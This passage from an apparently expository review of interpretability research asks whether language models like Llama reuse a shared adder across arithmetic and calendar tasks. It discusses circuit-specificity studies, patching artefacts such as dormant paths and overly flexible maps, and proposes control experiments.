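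Tasks may also share components only because their answers have the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse of attention heads between a symbolic task and one in ordinary language. Both tasks require a yes-or-no answer, so the experiment can't separate shared reasoning from shared steps in producing the answer. The names and colours tasks raise a similar concern because the model ends both by copying a word from the prompt. Four of the seven mover heads in the capital cities circuit also appear in both the names and colours circuits, even though the capital cities task otherwise works quite differently.

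### Consistency and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether shared components reflect a shared algorithm or just something that every task needs. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the names task, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions.

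They built a circuit for each task in three steps:

1. For each of 1,000 examples, estimate how much every unit matters to the answer and keep the top 10%.
2. Keep the units that appear in at least half of these 1,000 lists. This is the task circuit.
3. Set the circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new examples.

Patching every unit separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effect of patching each one. They multiplied the change in the unit's activation between two prompts by the sensitivity of the answer to that activation. They calculated the sensitivity in two ways, using EAP-IG and RelP. They first defined a unit as a whole attention head or MLP block, then as a single MLP neuron.

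Their first measure is consistency, or reuse between examples. If $S$ is the task circuit and $C_i$ is the list for example $i$, then

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

The second, necessity, compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random control. The control has the same number of units and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, all from outside the circuit:

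$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

The last measure is specificity. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap for $A$ is $\Delta_A^A$ minus the average of $\Delta_A^B$ over the other five tasks. A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit harms accuracy on $A$ about as much, on average, as removing $A$'s own circuit.

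| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse between examples (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (mean, in points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of whole components are consistent but hardly specific. The 5.4-point gap under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of about 13 points each, while the other three models are close to zero. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

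The main reason is that these circuits consist mostly of MLP blocks, especially under EAP-IG. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, so a circuit made of the top 10% has about 24 components. Its addition circuit consists of 24 MLP blocks and no attention heads, and its circuits for the other tasks are nearly the same. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks plus some heads. A model without its MLP blocks would fail at almost any task. Too few MLP blocks remain outside such a circuit for the random control to match it fully, so the necessity of 0.56 is probably too high.

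Llama-3.2-3B has 17 components that appear in the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One head mostly attends to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attend to the relevant words whatever the task. These components are good candidates for general machinery, although Li and Subramani didn't analyse what the MLP blocks do.

The result also makes overlap weaker evidence of a shared algorithm, since even the circuits for addition and science questions overlapped. This is less of a problem for the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found between the names and colours tasks, because they counted only attention heads. But they didn't test whether removing the shared heads would damage unrelated tasks.

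The choice of method also affects the circuits greatly. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP circuits of whole components had an average overlap of only 0.23, while pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

#### Why neuron circuits vary

Neuron circuits are much more specific, except on the names task, where removing the circuit did not reduce accuracy. Only the two sets of science questions have neuron circuits that overlap much with each other. However, only a small share of an example's important neurons belong to its task's circuit.

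Some variation between examples is expected in a module like Llama's adder, because different sums rely on different neurons, so low reuse might not mean that the model lacks a stable method for the task. A neuron whose gate opens mainly for multiples of five could be essential to the questions it helps with, yet be left off a list of neurons that matter in at least half of all examples. The module would be the whole group of neurons, even though no single example used all of them.

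Li and Subramani also tried learned features in place of neurons in Gemma 2 2B, but this did not solve the problem in general. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits, and their reuse was only slightly higher on most tasks. On addition, however, reuse rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features.

In another test, Li and Subramani split each pair of whole-component circuits into shared units and units found in only one circuit, keeping only units that mattered in every example. On five of the six tasks, removing the shared units did the most damage. But removing the units found only in the addition circuit cut accuracy on addition by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Addition was also the only task for which the two methods' neuron circuits had an overlap above 0.3. These models therefore seem to have more dedicated machinery for addition than for the other tasks.

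#### Specific to a task or to an operation?

A shared module can fail a specificity test because it is shared. Suppose Li and Subramani had included questions about months, and the model used the same adder for these and for sums. Removing the months circuit would also harm addition, so the gap for addition would shrink. A small gap alone is therefore not enough to tell a shared module from general machinery.

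A better test for a shared adder would group tasks by the operation they need:

$$\text{specificity to addition} = \text{average drop on tasks that need addition} - \text{average drop on tasks that don't}.$$

General machinery would score near zero because it affects both groups, while a shared adder would score high. Feucht and colleagues tested ablations of the 28 neurons on months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, which all belong to the first group. Testing the same model on the names task or the science questions would cover the second group.

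Li and Subramani acknowledge that their measure assumes each task should have its own circuit. They suggest that training might instead produce reusable operations that support many behaviours, which could help models generalise. They point out that a model can learn new tasks from examples in its prompt, probably because it applies the same operations for finding and linking information in each new context. On this view, the components that all six tasks share are worth studying for their own sake.

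### Different circuits for the same operation

Circuits can also differ when the task is always addition. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun ranked the model's connections by how much removing each one changed performance, then compared the rankings across combinations. Grouping combinations with a rank correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families, including one for numbers of equal length and another for sums with a longer first number.

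Accuracy varied with these families. The model tended to do better when the longer number came first, and reversing the order sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 points. Sun concluded that the model doesn't fully use the fact that a + b equals b + a.

This doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma has five adders. The number of families depends on the threshold, and at 0.4 all the combinations belong to one family. The scores also cover the whole model, including the parts that read the digits and bring them together. Those parts could differ with the length of the numbers even if a single component did the adding.

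Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether differences between circuits reflect different mechanisms. They kept the task the same and changed only how common the words were, using four bands of word frequency and one mixed condition. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model had to produce the target. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits with ACDC, an automatic method that removes connections with little effect on the output. They ran it three times for each condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

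At first, the model seemed to have special circuitry for rare and common words. Circuits for words in the same frequency band were slightly more alike than circuits for words in different bands. In the largest model, only 15% of the connections found appeared in every condition.

But the connections found in only one condition weren't specialised for it. In the largest model, adding them to the core of connections that all conditions shared raised accuracy by 76 points on the band where ACDC had found them and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 1 point. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy.

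Repeating the search on new examples from the same band also changed the circuit. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three runs, yet circuits from different runs worked equally well on each other's examples. Bayat Makou and colleagues call such differences "phantom specialization". They think that the model has several redundant routes for the same information and that small differences in the prompts determine which ones ACDC keeps.

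They also patched activations between prompts with rare and common words. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and patches between frequency bands worked as well as patches within a band. This is limited evidence about the mechanism, because the patches worked best in late layers, at the position where the model produces its answer. By then the activations probably hold the answer, which would transfer however the model had found it.

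The study also lacks an example of real specialisation for comparison, because the model got 0% right on the reversed copying task meant to provide one. So it's unclear whether the tests would detect two different mechanisms. The evidence from adding connections is still strong, because a mechanism that served only rare words shouldn't help with common ones.

The way researchers score a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies list a circuit's components and keep all of each component's outgoing connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the connections that ACDC had chosen. For the largest model's shared core, accuracy was 85 points higher when all the connections were kept. A list of heads can therefore look like a complete account of a task when much of the accuracy depends on connections that nobody has identified.

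Merullo and colleagues' results for larger models support the same conclusion. They compared the ten most important heads for the names task with the ten most important for the colours task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the heads that GPT-2 XL used for names played the same role in the colours task, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more paths through the network, which makes it less likely that two tasks will depend on exactly the same heads.

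### Recognising a computation in different networks

Independently trained networks are an extreme case because they have no parts in common. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for what stays the same across them. The method finds directions along which a network's activations vary a lot and which strongly affect the output, then tests the resulting subspace by ablation. Schiffman calls the subspace a core if keeping only that subspace preserves performance and removing it destroys performance.

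The simplest experiment trained three small transformers to predict sequences of four symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The networks started from different random weights and ended with very different ones. Each had a core of 3 dimensions out of 64. The three cores were nearly perpendicular to each other, but their contents matched almost perfectly after a suitable change of coordinates, with correlations near 0.99. Looking for the same directions in each network would have missed this similarity. The step-to-step changes in each core's activity also reproduced the rules that generated the sequences.

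Schiffman then trained three transformers to add numbers modulo 53. All three learned to add by rotation, but with different frequencies. So networks can have the same kind of adder without sharing neurons or circles.

The cores became harder to identify with continued training. Under weight decay, a common training technique that pushes weights towards zero, they grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. A network still needed about the same number of dimensions for addition, but Schiffman had to remove far more dimensions to stop it from adding.

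The reason is that weight decay favours spreading the same job over many rotations. Suppose that rotation $k$ has strength $\alpha_k$, and that each unit of strength adds $\psi_k$ to the lead of the correct answer over the others. Training then looks for the smallest

$$\sum_k \alpha_k^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_k \alpha_k\psi_k \ge \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the lead that the network needs. With a single rotation, the strength must be $\delta/\psi$ and the cost is $\delta^2/\psi^2$. With two equally useful rotations, each needs only half the strength, so each costs a quarter as much and the total cost is halved. With ten, the cost falls to a tenth.

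After enough training, a network may therefore contain far more addition machinery than it needs. Removing a few rotations leaves the others working, so an ablation understates what the removed part could do. This might partly explain why Llama still gets a quarter of its sums right without the 28 neurons, although nobody has tested this.

Schiffman also studied six pretrained language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In each, one direction in the late layers largely controlled whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. Reversing it made GPT-2 Medium write "all men is created equal". When the models read the same prompts, their positions along their respective directions correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between model families.

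The names task needed two cores, one at the repeated name and one at the end of the prompt. A single core at the end could control the answer, but removing it barely affected performance. Schiffman fit a linear rule that predicts how a change in the first core affects the second. A rule fitted to the same model explained 77% of the change in the second core on average, and a rule from another model explained 60% after translating between the two models' activations. So the models are similar in how the steps fit together as well as in the information they hold.

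These experiments compare the same task in different networks, so they don't show that any one network shares a module between tasks. The method also finds only what affects an output the researcher has chosen, such as singular versus plural verbs, so it doesn't reveal which other tasks use the same core.

An adder like Llama's in another model would have different neurons, perhaps many more of them, and might write its result in different directions. Patching sums between tasks would be a better way to recognise it than looking for the same neurons, because that test doesn't depend on which neurons do the adding.

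## Could the shared module be an artefact of the method that found it?

Researchers infer that Llama has an adder from what happens when they fit probes, train subspaces, copy activations and switch neurons off. Each of these methods can produce convincing evidence of a shared module in a network that has none. Critics have described several ways this can happen, most of which can be tested for.

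### Probes that learn too much

A probe has parameters of its own, so part of its accuracy can come from its own training. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks as a remedy in 2019. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They called the difference in accuracy selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

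If a probe scored 97% on the real labels and 95% on random ones, its high score would tell us little about the network.

Control tasks didn't end the argument about how powerful a probe should be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) list several later proposals, such as measuring the trade-off between a probe's complexity and its accuracy, and conclude that researchers never settled the question.

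The number probes for Llama included a control of this kind, although Feucht and colleagues don't describe it that way. The probes for all 150 periods learned from the same activations and had the same number of parameters, so they had the same capacity to memorise. If memorising were enough for a probe to succeed, a period of 7 would have worked as well as a period of 10, but among the shorter periods only those that suit base 10 did notably better.

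These probes also can't add the two inputs themselves. Each one computes a weighted sum of the 4,096 entries in the residual stream. If the stream held only the two inputs, as separate points on circles, a probe could read cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y. No weighted sum of these gives cos(x + y), which requires multiplying them. When both inputs run through full cycles, the best such probe does no better than always predicting the average. A good fit therefore means the network has already combined the two numbers.

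A probe is less likely to transfer to a new task by accident than to be accurate on new sums. If it has learned quirks of the addition prompts, it will score well on other addition prompts because they share those quirks. But its training prompts contained no months, so it can find a circle of period 10 in the months questions only if the model encodes sums in the same directions there.

Even so, probes can't show that the network uses the sum, so Feucht and colleagues also changed the activations and observed the answers.

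### How a patch can wake a dormant path

Changing activations can mislead in a different way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output. For an input x, the hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

Only unit 3 carries the input to the output. Unit 1 holds a copy of the input, but the output doesn't depend on it, so it is disconnected. Unit 2 could change the output, but it is always zero, so it is dormant.

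Suppose we run the network on 1 and copy in activations from a run on 5. A patch that transfers the input should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What we copy from the run on 5 | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal direction between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

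The last row is misleading. The diagonal direction is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The run on 1 has a reading of $1/\sqrt2$ along this direction and the run on 5 has a reading of $5/\sqrt2$, entirely because of unit 1. The patch raises the first reading to match the second by moving the activations along the diagonal, which adds 2 to both units. Unit 2 is now 2 instead of 0, and the output rises by 4. Variation in a disconnected unit has led the patch to activate a dormant one, yet the output is exactly what we would expect from copying the input.

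Feucht and colleagues found Llama's subspaces with distributed alignment search, which looks for directions that produce the predicted output. That criterion does not favour unit 3 over the diagonal.

#### The same trap in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 small, on the names task. The inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and the mover heads in later layers use this information to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

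They used distributed alignment search to find two directions for the position of the names, one in the MLP's hidden units and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They copied each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. If a direction holds the position, copying it should make the model switch to the wrong name. They measured how much copying reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, where 100% removes the lead and anything above that reverses it. They also counted how often the answer switched.

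| What they copied | Reduction in the lead | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

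The MLP direction follows the pattern of the toy network. It has a clear effect by itself, but copying all the hidden units has no effect, and most of the direction's effect disappears when its disconnected part is removed. The 3,072 hidden units feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activity are disconnected and can vary without affecting the rest of the model.

The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks. It also resembles a direction that Makelov and colleagues found without any search, by calculating what would most shift the later heads' attention from one name to the other. The similarity between the two is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

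Testing on new examples doesn't catch this problem. Makelov and colleagues tested every direction on sentences with different names, places and wording, and the MLP direction still worked. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between a component that writes a piece of information and one that reads it.

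#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the search method, which several of them had developed. They consider the MLP result too weak to mislead anyone. The patch switched 4% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, so they would have reported that they had found nothing. When they repeated the experiment, patching the MLP switched about 4% of answers and patching the residual stream switched 70%.

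They also object to measuring the lead, because a patch can halve it without changing the model's behaviour, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. In GPT-2 small, though, the right name starts out about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and cutting the lead by 46.7% leaves it roughly six times as likely. Makelov and colleagues argue that a component with an effect of this size matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone, because several components often carry the same signal.

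Another objection is that the check itself can reject a correct direction. Wu and colleagues applied it to unit 3 of the toy network, the path that really carries the input. Part of that direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, because unit 2 counts double and the two contributions cancel. Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction would fail the check.

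This result depends on the length of the remainder. If we stretch the remainder to length one, as patching a subspace normally requires, the output is 5 again. But the diagonal direction also gives 5 when stretched, and 2.6 when not. So the check can't distinguish the true path from the false one in this network, with or without stretching. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

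Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that "illusion" is the wrong word, because they see such directions as facts about how the network spreads information over its units. The toy network could equally be computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the three hidden units would make the diagonal look like the true path and unit 3 like part of a false one. But they think real models are different, because attention heads and MLPs do distinct jobs and a rotation would have to mix them.

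Makelov and colleagues also searched for directions that make a model state a different fact, such as a new city for the Eiffel Tower. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction only has to produce the answer used to train it, and that nobody should expect it to work for other facts.

Despite the dispute, both groups found that the method worked well in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there because every update at a position has to pass through the stream, so none can bypass the patch. They also recommend checking what the direction does inside the model, as well as how it affects the answer.

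### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search has another built-in limit. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, assigns some coordinates to a variable and copies only those. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if a more flexible map φ replaces the rotation. The swap is then between $\phi(h_o)$ and $\phi(h_c)$, and the inverse map $\phi^{-1}$ converts the result back into an activation.

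They proved that if φ can be any reversible map, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
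- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Activations keep enough information to identify the input. A flexible map can therefore do the calculation itself: it can work out which question an activation came from, determine what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. Applied to Llama, one such map could appear to show that the model adds 8 and 6, and another that it moves around a ring of months. Both would be right on every trial.

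Sutter and colleagues then tested how easily real maps reach this point. They trained a small network to take two pairs of vectors and output "true" if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm first checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With rotations, the search found these two intermediate results in the early layers but did much worse in the third. With non-linear maps, it found them almost perfectly in every layer, so it no longer showed where the network stores them. The most flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

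Their other experiment used the names task and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learn the task. Non-linear maps still aligned them with an algorithm that solves it, and they aligned untrained models of every size perfectly. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training.

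The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names and tested on another, accuracy was low. Rotations were also much less likely to give misleading results. Their accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model roughly followed the model's progress on the task, though it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy. The researchers find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify a preference for rotations. They advise choosing the kind of map case by case, depending on whether there are reasons to think the model stores the information linearly.

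There is some support for restricting the search to linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), write that nobody has yet found a pretrained language model that stores a variable non-linearly and uses it. They do know of small networks that seem to, such as a recurrent network trained to repeat sequences of symbols, which stores them in layers like an onion.

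However, linear maps can find false variables. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a linear map links unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable the researcher proposed. In one experiment, the search found a pathway in which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps that combine a rotation with a further linear step are more likely to find such false pathways than rotations alone, although rotations sometimes miss real structure. Feucht and colleagues used only rotations, so their search was less likely to find false pathways.

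### Activations the network never produces

A patch combines part of one activation with the rest of another, and the network may never produce that combination itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured how far three common methods move activations from their usual range: distributed alignment search, patching along the difference between two averages, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that are rarely active. It used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least movement that turns one cloud of points into another. Altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other, even with methods that change the model's answers as intended.

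In the toy network, natural activations all have the form (x, 0, x). The false patch produced (3, 2, 1) and the correct patch on unit 3 produced (1, 0, 5), and no input could produce either. An unnatural activation is therefore a reason for further checks, especially if it is far from any activation the network produced in training, but it doesn't settle whether a result is false.

In the steering experiments on Llama, Feucht and colleagues enlarged each number circle to ten times its natural radius, r. Without steering, a change from one sum to another moves the point on that circle by at most 2r. The steering moved it by at least 9r, which is at least four and a half times as far.

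### How the Llama study holds up

#### Evidence that an artefact would struggle to produce

Feucht and colleagues searched in the residual stream, where a false path is least likely. Copying the whole vector at the last position also transferred the answer after about layer 18, whereas in the GPT-2 example of a false path, copying the whole MLP failed. They started each search among the directions that account for at least 90% of the variation in the activations. Dormant directions hardly vary, so the search should have started away from them, although training could still have moved it towards them.

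The subspaces for months, weekdays, hours and addition were trained separately, and none was trained to move a sum between tasks. When the activations for "six months after August" made the model answer 14 to an unrelated sum, nothing in the training had pushed the subspaces towards that result. This makes swaps between tasks a much better test than accuracy within a task. A dormant path could explain the swaps only if it happened to use the same code for numbers in both tasks and worked in both directions, as the swaps did.

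The overlap between the subspaces is weaker evidence than it looks. Feucht and colleagues compared it with the overlap between 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces, which should be around 0.05 on their scale from 0 to 1. But the trained subspaces all started among the directions with the most variation at the same position in the same model. Subspaces for two unrelated tasks might also overlap more than random ones because both tasks require the model to represent an answer there. A better baseline would be the overlap with the answer subspace for an unrelated task, such as naming capital cities.

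The neurons provide evidence that the search couldn't have created. A neuron's writing direction is part of Llama's weights, which stayed frozen during the search. Training a subspace can change which neurons appear to write into it, but it can't make them fire periodically or make neurons with the same period write to the same circle.

The neurons also mattered in all six other wordings that Feucht and colleagues tried. They tested these wordings only with ablation, so it's unknown whether sums also transfer into and out of them.

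#### Where the study is weaker

The subspaces' accuracy within each task is weak evidence that they would work on new questions. Feucht and colleagues used only questions that Llama answers correctly, which leaves 70 of the 98 weekday questions and 188 of the 288 about months. Each weekday question appears in about a hundred of the training pairs, and the test pairs use the same questions. The search for an eight-dimensional subspace adjusts nearly 33,000 numbers, so it could have fitted peculiarities of the 70 questions. The researchers also chose the number of dimensions by accuracy on the test pairs, which makes the reported accuracy slightly too high.

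Using only correct answers also limits what the months questions can show. In 66 of the 188 questions, the sum is 12 or less and so equals the month's position in the year. These questions can't help to distinguish an adder from a circuit that tracks months. The swaps into addition partly make up for the restriction to correct answers, since they also recover the right sum from many questions that Llama gets wrong.

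The steering results need similar caution because of the size of the push and because they varied widely between prompts, which the average hides. Feucht and colleagues take both as signs that the circles at layer 18 may not fully control the later layers. The swaps between tasks are more convincing because they insert only values that the model itself produced and, for calendar months, replace at most 24 of the 4,096 dimensions.

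The count of 28 neurons depends on a threshold that the researchers chose by eye. So does the finding that nearly all the tasks' neurons are among those for addition. The strong correlation between the tasks' scores doesn't depend on the threshold, because it was calculated over every neuron in the layer. Repeating the ablations with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 would show how much the other results depend on the choice.

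The numbering of the weekdays is the clearest case of adjusting a prediction after seeing the result. Feucht and colleagues expected Monday to be 1. When they copied activations from weekday questions into sums, the model's numbers followed the expected pattern but were four too high. They then used Monday = 5 to predict the results of copying in the opposite direction, which worked reasonably well. Fitting the shift on one experiment and testing it on another is better than fitting it to both.

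The vectors that Llama uses to choose its next word also give some independent support for the shift. Among them, "Tuesday" is most similar to 16 and "Wednesday" to 17. The last digits match the shifted numbering, in which Monday is 5, Tuesday is 6 and Wednesday is 7. The similarities among the vectors for input words are much noisier. The months need no shift, so the case for a shared adder is stronger for them.

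The most important gap is in the ablations. If Llama computed 14 during a months question but reached February by another route, the swaps between tasks would give much the same results, because the sum would still be present for later layers to use. So the main evidence that the model depends on the 28 neurons is the drop in accuracy without them, but the study doesn't compare them with 28 other neurons or measure the effect on an unrelated task.

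Li and Subramani made both comparisons for their circuits, and their results show why the first one matters. On true-or-false logic questions, a model used largely the same attention heads and MLP blocks from one example to the next, but removing them did little more damage than removing a random set of the same size.

For Llama, 28 random neurons would be a weak control, since many neurons in the layer probably do little on any given question. A fairer control would use neurons that contribute about as much to the residual stream as the 28 do. Reversing the signs of the 28 can't replace this control, because it supplies a wrong sum.

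### Tests that would make a strong case

No single experiment excludes every kind of false module. A strong case for a shared adder, in Llama or another model, would combine these tests:

1. **Hold out whole questions.** Train the subspaces without any question about August, or without any offset of seven, and test them on exactly those questions and on new wordings.
2. **Give the search something false to find.** Assign each question a random month as its answer, and train a subspace to transfer that. Its accuracy shows how much the search can achieve by memorising. Running the search on a copy of the model with random weights would serve a similar purpose.
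3. **Swap sums between tasks in both directions, with predictions fixed in advance.** This includes the numbering of the weekdays, which researchers could take from the model's word vectors before they patch anything.
4. **Stay close to natural activations.** Measure how far each patch moves the activations compared with the ordinary variation between prompts, and report steering at natural strength for individual prompts.
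5. **Remove the neurons and suitable controls.** The controls should match the original neurons in number and in the size of their contribution. The tests should include tasks that need no addition, such as the names task, to measure specificity.
6. **Check other ways of choosing the neurons.** The results should change gradually as the threshold changes, and a method that doesn't use the trained subspaces should find many of the same neurons.

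Feucht and colleagues have done most of the third test. The controls in the fifth test would be the quickest to add, because they need no training and can reuse the existing ablation experiments. If removing the 28 neurons left the names task intact and removing the matched neurons left addition intact, the damage to months, weekdays and hours would be hard to explain without a component they share with addition.
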